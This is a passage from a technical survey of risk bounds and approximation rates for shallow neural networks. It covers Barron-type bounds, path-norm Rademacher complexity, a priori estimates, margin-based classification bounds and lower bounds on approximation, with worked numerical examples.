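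More recent work improves the exponent slightly. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, study targets with a finite Fourier moment of order $s$, so that $s=1$ is essentially Barron's class. They also count parameters, but in deep ReLU networks with $S$ nonzero weights of bounded size. Up to logarithms, these reach a squared approximation error of $S^{-1-2s/d}$, where Barron's argument gives only $1/m$. Balancing this against an estimation error of $S/n$ gives

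$$S\approx n^{\frac{d}{2d+2s}},\qquad \text{risk}\approx n^{-\frac{d+2s}{2d+2s}}.$$

For $s=1$ the exponent is 0.545 in ten variables and 0.505 in 100. Ma and Yang also prove that no estimator can have a better exponent over the whole class, so Barron's exponent of 1/2 is nearly the best possible in high dimensions. They write that they know of no earlier risk bounds for these functions, although the 1994 theorem covers $s=1$.

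### Limits of the bound

The estimator has to find the exact minimum over a finite grid of weights, and nobody trains networks this way. McCaffrey and Gallant, in *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks*, extended the analysis to continuously varying weights with the same order of risk, as Barron reports in a closing remark. Finding the exact minimum is the harder problem, because gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks*, make the search easier by adding neurons one at a time. Each new neuron only has to match the remaining error to within a constant factor of the best possible match. This replaces one search over about $md$ weights with $m$ searches over about $d$ weights each, but no known method is certain to solve even these smaller searches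 quickly.

The 1994 proof assumes bounded responses for convenience, but this assumption rules out normal noise. Klusowski and Barron allow unbounded noise with sufficiently thin tails. They clip the network's output at a level that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$ or $\log n$, depending on the tails, and the risk bound grows only by logarithmic factors.

The factor $d/n$ is more restrictive. It arises because the grid discretizes each of the $d$ inner weights of a neuron separately. Klusowski and Barron use a smaller set of weight vectors. Any $w$ with $\|w\|_1\le1$ is a weighted average of the zero vector and vectors with a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. By the sampling argument of Maurey's lemma, the average of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ draws from these $2d+1$ vectors can approximate $w$ to the required accuracy $\varepsilon$. The logarithm of the number of such averages is of order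 $\log(d)/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for the grid.

For smooth activations, the resulting risk is of order $(\log d/n)^{1/3}$ when the target's variation norm is 1. With a million examples and 10,000 variables, this rate is 0.021, while the familiar rate $(d\log(n/d)/n)^{1/2}$ is 0.21. With ten variables, the familiar rate is slightly better, at 0.011 against 0.013. For activations with kinks, such as ReLU, the exponent drops to 1/4 if the weights vary continuously but stays at 1/3 if they are restricted to a grid.

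The 1994 bound is also vacuous for large networks. Once $md$ exceeds $n$, the estimation term is above $\log n$, and the bound usually becomes useless well before that. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, $C_f=1$ and constants of 1, the bound is smallest at three neurons, where it is 0.76. Barron therefore restricts the search to $m\le n/d$, which excludes every over-parameterized network. This restriction comes from the method of counting, not from large networks themselves. Yang and Zhou (2023) prove in *Nonparametric regression using over-parameterized shallow ReLU neural networks* that over-parameterized networks can learn certain smooth functions at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, if one suitably constrains or penalizes the size of their weights.

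## Risk bounds that measure the size of the weights

Bartlett (1998) showed in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* that, in classification, a limit on the size of the weights can replace a count of parameters in a risk bound. His conference paper *For valid generalization* states the theorems with proof sketches.

### Margins and small weights

Suppose the labels $y$ are $1$ and $-1$, and the network predicts the sign of its output $f(x)$. The margin of an example is the product $yf(x)$. It is positive when the prediction is right, and large when the output is also far from zero. Fix a level $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every network in the family has a misclassification probability of at most

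$$\big(\text{share of training examples with margin below }\gamma\big)+\sqrt{\frac2n\Big(D\ln\frac{50en}{D}\,\log_2(1250n)+\ln\frac4\delta\Big)} .$$

Here $D$ is the fat-shattering dimension of the family at scale $\gamma/16$. It is the largest number of points that can be given reference levels, one per point, such that for every combination of above and below, some network in the family lies on the chosen side of each level by at least $\gamma/16$. Networks with small weights cannot vary that much at many points independently.

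For one-hidden-layer sigmoid networks whose outer weights have absolute values summing to at most $A$, Bartlett bounds the dimension at scale $\gamma$ by order $A^2d/\gamma^2$, up to logarithms. If the inputs lie in $[-1,1]^d$ and the inner weights of each neuron also satisfy $\|w_j\|_1\le A$, the bound is of order $A^6\ln d/\gamma^4$. Neither bound depends on the width $m$.

The proof uses Maurey's lemma, the sampling argument behind Barron's 1993 theorem. If every neuron's output lies between $-1$ and $1$, then on any sample, some average of about $A^2/\gamma^2$ suitably scaled neurons is within $\gamma$ of the whole network in root mean square. For $A=10$ and $\gamma=0.5$, that is 400 neurons, even if the whole network has a million. The proof therefore only needs to count networks of this smaller size.

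Training usually minimizes squared error rather than the number of small margins, but a small squared error forces most margins to be large. If the mean squared error on the training set is $\varepsilon$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the examples have a margin below $\gamma$. With an error of 0.04, at most 16 percent of the margins can be below 0.5. Bartlett took the theorem as support for weight decay and for early stopping, which ends training before the weights have grown.

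The constants are large enough that the square root in the bound is 0.99 even with 60,000 examples and a fat-shattering dimension of only 100. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000) improved the bounds for networks with a limit on the sum of absolute weights, using the whole distribution of margins on the training set.

### Which limits on the weights control complexity

The weights of a network can be measured in many ways, and not all of them make the width irrelevant. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, studied a family of measures for ReLU networks. They take the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights entering each neuron, which is $(\sum_i|w_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and combine the results over the neurons of a layer with an $\ell_q$ norm. Let $\Gamma$ be the product of these norms over the two layers of a one-hidden-layer network. The Rademacher complexity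 of all networks with a given limit on $\Gamma$ is then at most

$$2\,\Gamma\,m^{\max(0,\;1-1/p-1/q)}\times\big(\text{complexity of linear functions whose weights have }\ell_p\text{ norm at most }1\big).$$

The bound does not depend on the width when $1/p+1/q\ge1$. Weight decay meets this condition, with $p=q=2$. A separate limit on the Euclidean length of each neuron's incoming weights does not, because it has $p=2$ and $q=\infty$. For example, a network can have 10,000 copies of one ReLU neuron with $|w|=1$, each with an outer weight of 0.01. The vector of outer weights has length 1, so every neuron, including the output neuron, is within the limit, but the network computes 100 times the original neuron. Its path norm is 100, and adding more copies can increase it further under the same limit.

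Neyshabur and colleagues also asked when the family of functions is convex, meaning that the average of two functions in it also belongs to it. For one hidden layer of unlimited width, $1/p+1/q\le1$ is sufficient, so weight decay satisfies both conditions. In terms of the path norm, placing two networks side by side and halving their outer weights gives a network that computes the average of the two functions. Its path norm is the average of the two path norms, so it stays within the same limit. The training error is not a convex function of the weights, but for squared loss it is a convex function of the network's outputs. Fitting an infinitely wide network under such a limit is therefore a convex problem over functions, an idea that goes back to the "convex neural networks" of Bengio and colleagues in 2005.

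Francis Bach analyzed these infinitely wide networks in 2017. The limit on the total weight allows functions, such as a single ReLU neuron, that a kernel method with a fixed distribution of inner weights represents poorly. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024) report in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* that the excess risk in Bach's analysis is of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$.

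### The path-norm bound

Take inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in the cube $[-1,1]^d$, and let $\mathcal F_Q$ be the set of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, of any width, whose path norm $\sum_k|a_k|\|w_k\|_1$ is at most $Q$. The biases need no separate treatment, because a bias is the weight of an additional input that always equals 1. The central estimate is

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_Q)\le 2Q\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}} .$$

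E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, credit it to Neyshabur and colleagues and give a short proof.

Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be random signs and write $w_k=\|w_k\|_1u_k$, so that $\|u_k\|_1=1$. Since a ReLU neuron lets one move a positive factor from the inner to the outer weight,

$$\sum_i s_if(x_i)=\sum_k a_k\|w_k\|_1\sum_i s_i\max(0,u_k\cdot x_i)\;\le\;Q\,\sup_{\|u\|_1\le1}\Big|\sum_i s_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i)\Big| .$$

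A weighted sum is never larger than the total weight times the largest term. A network therefore correlates best with the random signs by putting its whole path norm on a single direction $u$. Additional neurons don't increase this correlation, so the bound does not depend on the width.

The absolute value increases the bound by a factor of 2. For any signs, the supremum of the absolute value is at most the supremum of the sum plus the supremum of its negative, because both suprema are at least zero (take $u=0$). Flipping all the signs swaps these two suprema, so they have the same average over the signs.

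Next, the ReLU disappears. It never increases the distance between two numbers, and by a standard result called the contraction lemma, applying such a function to the outputs of a family cannot raise its Rademacher complexity. What remains is the linear function $u\cdot x$, and

$$\sup_{\|u\|_1\le1}\;u\cdot\sum_i s_ix_i=\max_j|v_j|,\qquad v_j=\sum_i s_ix_{ij} .$$

Each $v_j$ is a sum of $n$ terms of size at most 1 with random signs, which gives $\mathbb E\,e^{tv_j}\le e^{t^2n/2}$ for every $t$. The largest of the $2d$ numbers $\pm v_j$ therefore satisfies

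$$\mathbb E\max_j|v_j|\le\frac1t\ln\Big(2d\,e^{t^2n/2}\Big)=\frac{\ln(2d)}t+\frac{tn}2=\sqrt{2n\ln(2d)}\qquad\text{for }t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}} .$$

Dividing by $n$ and multiplying by $2Q$ completes the proof.

For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the bound is about $0.031\,Q$. Increasing the number of pixels to a million would raise it only to $0.044\,Q$. Any class of functions with outputs between $-1$ and 1 has a complexity of at most 1, so for these images the bound is informative only when the path norm is below about 32.

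If we use Euclidean lengths $|w|$ instead of $\|w\|_1$, the last step needs no logarithm. For inputs of length at most $r$, the complexity is at most $2Qr/\sqrt n$, where $Q$ now limits $\sum_k|a_k||w_k|$, the quantity that weight decay controls. An image of 784 pixel values between $-1$ and 1 has length at most 28, so the bound is about $0.23\,Q$ for $n = 60{,}000$. This coefficient is larger than the one for $\|w\|_1$, but the path norm can be up to 28 times smaller.

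### A bound in terms of the trained network

A Rademacher bound for $\mathcal F_Q$ requires choosing $Q$ before seeing the data, and the path norm of a trained network is known only afterward. E and colleagues solve this by applying the bound to $Q=1,2,3,\dots$ at once, and allowing the bound for $Q=l$ to fail with probability proportional to $\delta/l^2$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$. For a loss between 0 and $B$ whose slope is at most 1, all networks $\theta$ then satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

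$$\big|R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta)\big|\le\lambda_n\big(\|\theta\|_{\mathcal P}+1\big)+B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big(2c(\|\theta\|_{\mathcal P}+1)^2/\delta\big)}{n}},\qquad\lambda_n=4\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}},$$

where $\|\theta\|_{\mathcal P}$ is the path norm and $c=\pi^2/6$. This is an a posteriori bound, because its right side depends on the network that came out of training. E and colleagues take the term from the numerical solution of differential equations, where an a posteriori estimate measures the computed solution and an a priori estimate measures the true one.

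For the 60,000 images, $\lambda_n$ is 0.063, so the bound on the gap for a network with a path norm of 10 is about 0.69. This is more than 0.5, the largest possible value of half the squared error for a prediction between 0 and 1. The bound also does not show whether training will produce a small path norm, so it cannot be used by itself to predict how well a network will learn a given target.

### A bound in terms of the target

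The a priori theorem answers that for one particular training method. Let the target $f^*$ have values between 0 and 1 and a finite Barron norm, which for simplicity is at least 1. Clip the network's output to the same interval, and choose the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize

$$J(\theta)=\hat R(\theta)+\lambda\big(\|\theta\|_{\mathcal P}+1\big),$$

where $\hat R$ is half the mean squared error on the training set and $\lambda\ge\lambda_n$. If the labels have no noise and $\lambda=\lambda_n$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

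$$\mathbb E_x\big(f(x;\hat\theta)-f^*(x)\big)^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}^2}{m}+\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. Only the approximation error depends on the width, and it falls as $m$ grows. Once $m$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, which is 245 for 60,000 examples, the terms containing $n$ usually dominate, and a wider network neither improves the order of the bound nor makes it worse.

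The proof compares the trained network with one that nobody has to find. By the direct theorem for Barron space, some network $\tilde\theta$ of width $m$ has squared error at most $3\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}^2/m$ and path norm at most $2\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$. The a posteriori bound limits the difference between its training error and its risk, so

$$J(\tilde\theta)\le R(\tilde\theta)+(\lambda_n+\lambda)\big(2\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}+1\big)+\epsilon\le R(\tilde\theta)+6\lambda\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}+\epsilon ,$$

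where $\epsilon$ stands for terms of order $\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)/n}$. The minimizer does no worse on the penalized loss, which means $J(\hat\theta)\le J(\tilde\theta)$. The penalty is one part of $J$, and the training error is never negative, so

$$\lambda\big(\|\hat\theta\|_{\mathcal P}+1\big)\le J(\hat\theta)\le J(\tilde\theta) .$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ bounds the path norm of the trained network by about $8\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}+R(\tilde\theta)/\lambda$, plus a small term that depends on $\delta$. Finally, the a posteriori bound applies to $\hat\theta$ itself:

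$$R(\hat\theta)\le\hat R(\hat\theta)+\lambda_n\big(\|\hat\theta\|_{\mathcal P}+1\big)+\epsilon'\le J(\hat\theta)+\epsilon'\le J(\tilde\theta)+\epsilon' .$$

The middle inequality is why $\lambda$ must be at least $\lambda_n$. With a penalty that large, minimizing the penalized loss minimizes an upper bound on the risk, up to the remainder $\epsilon'$. This remainder grows only logarithmically with the trained network's path norm, which the previous step bounded.

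The constants make the bound weak at ordinary sample sizes. For a target with Barron norm 1 and 60,000 images, the term $6\lambda_n$ is 0.38. Always predicting 1/2 gives a loss (half the squared error) of at most 0.125, and $6\lambda_n$ falls to that level only at about 540,000 examples.

### Comparison with bounds that count neurons

The path-norm penalty grows with the size of the weights, while the penalty in Barron's 1994 estimator grows with the number of neurons. With a million examples in ten variables, a neuron of size $|a|\|w\|_1=1$ has to lower the mean squared error by about 0.02 to offset its path-norm penalty, and a neuron of size 0.01 has to lower it by 0.0002. Under the 1994 estimator, every neuron has to lower it by about 0.0004, whatever its size. The path norm therefore penalizes a very wide network of small neurons less than the 1994 estimator does.

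The table compares the rates as E and colleagues state them. The last two columns show the results for a million examples, the best width, constants of 1 and a target of norm 1.

| Source | Squared error, up to constants | Covers $m\ge n$ | 10 variables | 10,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barron (1994) | $\frac1m+\frac{md\ln n}{n}$ | No | 0.024 | 0.75 |
| Klusowski and Barron (2016) | $\big(\frac{\ln d}{n}\big)^{1/3}$ | No | 0.013 | 0.021 |
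| E and colleagues | $\frac1m+\ln n\,\big(\frac{\ln d}{n}\big)^{1/2}$ | Yes | 0.021 | 0.042 |

The exponent 1/2 is better than 1/3 and nearly the best possible, but at a million examples the factor $\ln n\approx14$ outweighs this advantage. In 10,000 variables, the rate of E and colleagues becomes smaller than that of Klusowski and Barron only at about 640 million examples. Without noise, as in the theorem above, the factor disappears and a separate term $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ remains. This lowers the last entry to about 0.007.

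The rows also assume different things about the target. Barron's bound requires a finite Fourier moment, while the path-norm theorem requires a finite Barron norm. For smooth targets such as the Gaussian, the estimate of the Barron norm was far larger than the moment, so setting both to 1 understates the path-norm bound relative to Barron's. For a target made of a few ReLU neurons, Barron's bound does not apply because the moment is infinite.

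A single ReLU neuron as the target also separates networks from kernel methods. A kernel method that fixes the uniform distribution over inner weights has a risk bound of the same form, $\|f^*\|/\sqrt n$, but with a different norm. The neuron's Barron norm is 1, while its kernel norm is infinite because representing it would require putting all the weight on one direction out of a continuum. E and colleagues trained both methods on this target and fitted the risk by $n^{-\beta}$. In 10, 100 and 1,000 variables, $\beta$ was 1.18, 1.23 and 1.02 for networks, and 0.50, 0.35 and 0.14 for the kernel method. In 1,000 variables, halving the error therefore takes about 140 times as many examples for the kernel method and about twice as many for the network. The networks' exponents exceed the guaranteed 1/2 because the theorem must hold for every target in the Barron space.

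### Noise

The Rademacher argument requires a bounded loss, but normally distributed noise can make the loss on a single example arbitrarily large. E and colleagues therefore cap each example's loss at $B_n^2/2$, where $B_n$ grows like $\sigma^2\ln n$ and $\sigma$ describes the width of the noise. Noise large enough to reach the cap is so rare that capping changes the risk by at most a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$. They also multiply the penalty by $B_n$, and the estimation terms grow by factors of up to $B_n^2$. They describe this as a few additional logarithms, but $B_n^2$ is about 220 for $\sigma=1$ and a million examples.

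### Classification

For labels 0 and 1, the target $f^*(x)$ is the probability that $y=1$ at the input $x$, and the classifier predicts 1 where the network's output is at least 1/2. A classifier of this kind errs more often than the best possible one by at most

$$2\,\mathbb E|f-f^*|\le2\sqrt{\mathbb E(f-f^*)^2} .$$

The square root halves the exponent of $n$, so the bound on the excess misclassification rate is of order $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}/\sqrt m+\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. Halving the term in $n$ takes 16 times as many examples. E and colleagues expected that a more careful analysis or a stronger assumption about the data would improve the bound.

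E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *A Priori Estimates for Classification Problems Using Neural Networks*, make such an assumption, namely that the two classes occupy regions a positive distance apart. They define the complexity $Q$ of the problem as the smallest Barron norm of a function that is at least 1 on one class and at most $-1$ on the other. Training minimizes the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, which is zero when the margin is at least 1, plus a path-norm penalty. Their argument gives a misclassification probability of order

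$$Q\Big(\frac1{\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}}\Big),$$

so the rate in $n$ returns to $n^{-1/2}$. The logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$ leads to a similar bound with an additional logarithm. It never reaches zero, and without a penalty one could always lower it by scaling up a network that classifies every example correctly.

The complexity $Q$ depends on the shape of the classes as well as on the distance between them. If the classes lie on opposite sides of a gap between two parallel planes a distance $\Delta$ apart, $Q$ is at most $2/\Delta$. If they lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 2 in 100 variables, the function $2|x|-3$ separates them. The function $|x|$ is an average of ReLU neurons over all directions and has a Barron norm of about 25 (measured here with Euclidean lengths), so $Q$ is at most about 53.

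In general, $Q$ can grow exponentially with $d$, which follows from the path-norm bound. A grid with three values per coordinate in 20 variables has $3^{20}$ points. If functions of Barron norm at most $Q$ can realize every labeling of these points, then the same functions, with outputs clipped to $[-1,1]$, have a Rademacher complexity of 1 on them. The bound limits this complexity to about $5.5\,Q/3^{10}$, so at least one labeling requires $Q$ to exceed 10,000. E and Wojtowytsch use this argument for grids of any spacing.

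### Networks that fit the data exactly

A large network can often reach zero training error, and infinitely many choices of weights do so. E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study the one with the smallest path norm. For noise-free labels and a sufficiently wide network, its risk is of order

$$\frac{\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}^2+1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(2d)}+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}\Big).$$

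Since the training error is zero, the risk equals the generalization gap, so it is enough to bound the path norm. To do this, the proof adds two networks. The first approximates the target at the training inputs with path norm at most $2\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$. The second, a very wide network with random inner weights, fits the small residuals exactly with path norm at most $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$. Their sum fits the data with path norm at most $3\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$, so the smallest path norm among networks that fit the data satisfies the same bound.

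The theorem requires a width of $m\ge8n^2\ln(2n^2)/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities $K(x_i,x_j)$ between training inputs, and $K$ is the kernel with uniformly random inner weights. This eigenvalue is at most 1, so 1,000 examples need at least 116 million neurons, and 60,000 examples need at least about 650 billion.

That requirement is an artifact of the random construction. The $n$ values of $f^*$ at the training inputs form a point in $n$-dimensional space. Dividing this point by $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$ gives a weighted average of the points formed in the same way by single neurons of size 1 and their negatives. By Carathéodory's theorem, any such average needs at most $n+1$ of those points. So $n+1$ neurons can fit the data exactly with a path norm of at most $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$, and the risk bound follows as before.

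Noise is a more serious restriction, because a network that passes through noisy labels has to reproduce the noise, and the argument then no longer relates its path norm to that of the target. E and colleagues expect their result to deteriorate when labels are noisy, though they cite work on kernel regression in which fitting noisy data exactly did little harm in high dimensions. They also cite experiments in which minimum-norm solutions generalized very badly when the model was only slightly larger than necessary. Penalized training has neither problem, because its guarantee holds at every width and allows for noise.

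### Faster rates from a finer count

Liu and colleagues improve the exponent in the risk bound. The path-norm bound alone implies that networks with path norm at most 1 have a metric entropy of order $\ln d/\varepsilon^2$ at accuracy $\varepsilon$. This argument ignores how similar many of the neurons are to one another. Each neuron depends on only about $d$ numbers, so comparatively few neurons can stand in for all the others. Using a general theorem on averages of functions from such small sets, they lower the entropy to order $d\,\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+2)}$ for $d\ge5$. With a path-norm penalty and $R$ as the limit on the norms, the excess risk is then at most of order

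$$\lambda+\frac{R^2}{m}+R^2d^{1/3}\,n^{-\frac{d+2}{2d+2}} ,$$

apart from a logarithmic factor and a small term for clipping the outputs. The theorem needs no limit on the labels, only on how fast their moments grow, which covers normal noise and noise with somewhat heavier tails.

The improvement is significant when there are few variables. With 10 variables, the exponent is 0.545, which for 60,000 examples makes the rate 0.61 times as large as $n^{-1/2}$. With 784 variables, the exponent is 0.5006 and the rate improves by less than one percent. The larger factor in $d$ then outweighs this gain. It is $d$ to a power slightly above 1/4, or about 5.3, while the older bound has $\sqrt{\ln d}\approx2.6$.

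The entropy estimates of Siegel and Xu give a still better exponent, $(d+3)/(2d+3)$. Liu and colleagues object that nobody has worked out how the constant in those estimates depends on $d$. If it grows exponentially, the bound with the faster rate would again suffer from the curse of dimensionality.

### The penalty and the exact minimum

The a priori theorem applies to a network that exactly minimizes a penalized loss, and both the exact minimization and the penalty have drawn objections. E and colleagues call the explicit penalty the most unsatisfactory aspect of their result, since practitioners rely on the training procedure to find a good solution among the many that fit the data.

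They reply that unpenalized training depends on careful tuning, while the penalized problem is "well-posed", a term from mathematical physics for problems with stable solutions. They trained networks with 10,000 neurons to sort images into two classes. On 60,000 handwritten digits, the test accuracy was 97.8 percent with the penalty and 98.8 percent without it. On 10,000 color photographs, it was 86.9 percent with the penalty and 84.5 percent without it. When they increased the size of the random starting weights, the unpenalized networks got worse, while the penalized ones were much more stable. The experiments used a penalty ten times smaller than the theorem requires, so they support the method more than the theorem.

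For ReLU networks, weight decay is equivalent to a path-norm penalty with Euclidean lengths in place of $\|w\|_1$. The version of the Rademacher bound without the logarithm applies to this path norm, so a similar a priori bound covers a common training objective if the weight decay is strong enough.

The theorem assumes that $\hat\theta$ minimizes the penalized loss exactly, but the proof uses only $J(\hat\theta)\le J(\tilde\theta)$. The same bound therefore holds for any network whose penalized loss is no higher than the comparison network's, and if the loss is higher by $\eta$, the bound increases by only $\eta$. A poor local minimum would have a high penalized loss, which can be computed after training, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent avoids such minima.

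The problem is hard to solve exactly in general. Bach's algorithm adds one neuron at a time, and finding the best neuron to add is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. Liu and colleagues instead use a convex program that Pilanci and Ergen developed in 2020. On a fixed training set, a ReLU neuron is active on some examples and zero on the rest, and only finitely many such patterns are possible. Within one pattern, the neuron's output is linear in its weights. The program assigns a separate weight vector to every pattern, adds constraints that keep each vector consistent with its pattern, and penalizes the sizes of the vectors. For networks with at least $n+1$ neurons, its solution yields an exact minimizer of the original problem.

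The amount of computation depends on the number of patterns, which can reach $2r\,(e(n-1)/r)^r$ when the inputs span $r$ dimensions. For 1,000 examples, this is about 7 million in two dimensions and about $4\times10^{25}$ in ten. Liu and colleagues therefore call the method efficient only for inputs that lie in a low-dimensional space, and note that approximate versions of the program have worked well in practice.

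## Lower bounds on approximation and on learning

Comparing the upper bounds of two methods does not show which method is better, because the larger bound may only reflect a weaker proof. Klusowski and Barron proved a risk bound of order $n^{-1/3}$, and two years later E and colleagues proved one of about $n^{-1/2}$ for similar networks. The comparison with kernel methods has the same weakness so far. For a single ReLU neuron, the risk bound of the uniform kernel method is infinite, but the method's actual error could still be tiny. A lower bound settles such questions because it means that every method of a given type has at least a certain error on some target in a class.

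### Features fixed in advance

Barron proved the first such result for his class in the 1993 paper. Take the functions on the cube $[0,1]^d$ whose Fourier moment $C_{f,B}$ is at most $C$, and measure error by the root mean square over uniformly distributed inputs. For every choice of $m$ features $h_1,\dots,h_m$, some $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_m}\Big\|f-\sum_{j=1}^m c_jh_j\Big\|\;\ge\;\kappa\,\frac Cd\,m^{-1/d},$$

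where $\kappa$ is a universal constant. The features can be any functions at all, and the coefficients may depend on $f$. The only restriction is that one has to pick the features before knowing $f$.

The proof rests on a lemma about $2m$ orthonormal functions $e_1,\dots,e_{2m}$ and a subspace $G$ of dimension $m$. At least one of the $e_j$ has a squared distance of at least 1/2 from $G$. To see this, let $g_1,\dots,g_m$ be an orthonormal basis of $G$ and $P$ the projection onto $G$. Then

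$$\sum_{j=1}^{2m}\|Pe_j\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^{2m}\langle e_j,g_i\rangle^2\le\sum_{i=1}^m\|g_i\|^2=m .$$

The average of $\|Pe_j\|^2$ is therefore at most 1/2, so some $e_j$ has $\|Pe_j\|^2\le1/2$. Its squared distance from $G$ is $1-\|Pe_j\|^2\ge1/2$. For $m=1$, a line in the plane cannot be close to both coordinate unit vectors, and the diagonal minimizes the larger of the two distances.

Barron applies the lemma to the waves $\cos(2\pi k\cdot x)$, where $k$ is a vector of nonnegative whole numbers. Different waves are orthogonal on the cube, and each has a mean square of 1/2, apart from the constant one. The Fourier moment of such a wave is $2\pi\|k\|_1$, so the class contains it with amplitude $C/(2\pi\|k\|_1)$. The number of vectors $k$ with $\|k\|_1\le M$ is

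$$\binom{M+d}{d}\ge\Big(1+\frac Md\Big)^d .$$

If $M$ is large enough for this number to reach $2m$, the lemma yields a wave whose distance from the span of the features is at least half its amplitude, and therefore at least $C/(4\pi M)$. Some $M \le d(2m)^{1/d}$ is large enough, so the theorem follows with $\kappa=1/(8\pi)$.

With 20 variables, more than three million waves have $\|k\|_1\le8$. Each oscillates slowly enough to belong to the class with a substantial amplitude, and no short list of features can approximate them all well.

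For $d=20$, halving the lower bound takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as many fixed features. Barron's upper bound for fitted neurons, which is at most $C/\sqrt m$ with the sharpened constant, halves with four times as many neurons. One million fitted neurons therefore reach an error of at most $0.001\,C$ for every function in the class. Reaching the same error with fixed features takes more than $2\times10^{20}$ of them, because there are $4.3\times10^{20}$ waves with $\|k\|_1\le79$, and any list of half that many features has an error above $0.001\,C$ on at least one of these waves.

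The theorem concerns the worst function in the class, so polynomial features can still represent a polynomial exactly, and a user who knows something about the target can choose features to suit it. When $C$ is exponentially large in $d$, Barron's bound for fitted neurons is also weak, but he points out that fixed features can then need more than exponentially many terms.

### The exact rates for fitted neurons

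Barron's rate $m^{-1/2}$ for fitted neurons is not quite the best possible. Siegel and Xu (2022), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths*, found the exact exponent for neurons of the form $\max(0,w\cdot x+b)^k$, where $k=0$ stands for the step function and $k=1$ for ReLU. For targets with a variation norm of at most 1 on a bounded domain and $d\ge2$, the best root mean square error is of order

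$$m^{-\frac12-\frac{2k+1}{2d}} .$$

Makovoz proved the upper bound for steps in 1996, and Bach obtained the one for ReLU in 2017. Bach used results from geometric discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly a finite set of points can represent a continuous distribution. According to DeVore and colleagues, his argument had a gap in two and three dimensions, which later work closed. For $k\ge2$ the best earlier exponent was $-\frac12-\frac1d$. Siegel and Xu improved it and proved that the new exponent is the best possible for networks whose outer weights stay below a fixed limit. Their lower bound for steps also covers sigmoids of bounded variation, whose total rise and fall is finite.

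The table gives the factor $m^{-(2k+1)/(2d)}$, by which the exact rate improves on $m^{-1/2}$, for a million neurons.

| Neuron | Exact rate | 2 variables | 10 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step ($k=0$) | $m^{-1/2-1/(2d)}$ | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| ReLU ($k=1$) | $m^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$ | 0.00003 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Squared ReLU ($k=2$) | $m^{-1/2-5/(2d)}$ | 0.00000003 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

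Makovoz's improvement on Barron's rate comes from stratified sampling. Barron's proof draws all $m$ neurons from one population, while stratified sampling divides the population into groups of similar neurons and draws from each group. A step neuron has $d$ free parameters, $d-1$ for its direction and one for its threshold, so $m$ equal groups each have a diameter of about $m^{-1/d}$. Two step neurons whose parameters are $\delta$ apart differ only on a strip of width about $\delta$, so their root mean square difference is about $\sqrt\delta$. Sampling within the groups therefore multiplies the error $m^{-1/2}$ by $(m^{-1/d})^{1/2}$, which gives Makovoz's rate of $m^{-1/2-1/(2d)}$.

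For smoother neurons, Siegel and Xu approximate each neuron by interpolating between a few fixed neurons of the same group, then sample only the remainder, whose size is about $\delta^{k+1/2}$. With 100 variables and a million neurons, $m^{-1/d}$ is 0.87, so the members of a group are hardly more alike than members of the whole population. Halving the diameter of the groups would take $2^{100}$ times as many neurons. The gain therefore vanishes as $d$ grows. The rates also leave out constants that depend on $d$, which Siegel and Xu warn may be large.

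For the lower bound, Siegel and Xu construct many nearly orthogonal functions. They choose about $\delta^{-(d-1)}$ directions that differ by at least a constant multiple of $\delta$, and cut the ball into about $1/\delta$ parallel strips for each direction. On each strip they place a ripple that is constant along the strip, with height about $\delta^k$ so that its variation norm stays bounded. Strips with the same direction do not overlap, and where strips with different directions cross, the positive and negative parts of the ripples almost cancel. This gives about $N=\delta^{-d}$ functions, each with a root mean square of about $\delta^{k+1/2}=N^{-(2k+1)/(2d)}$.

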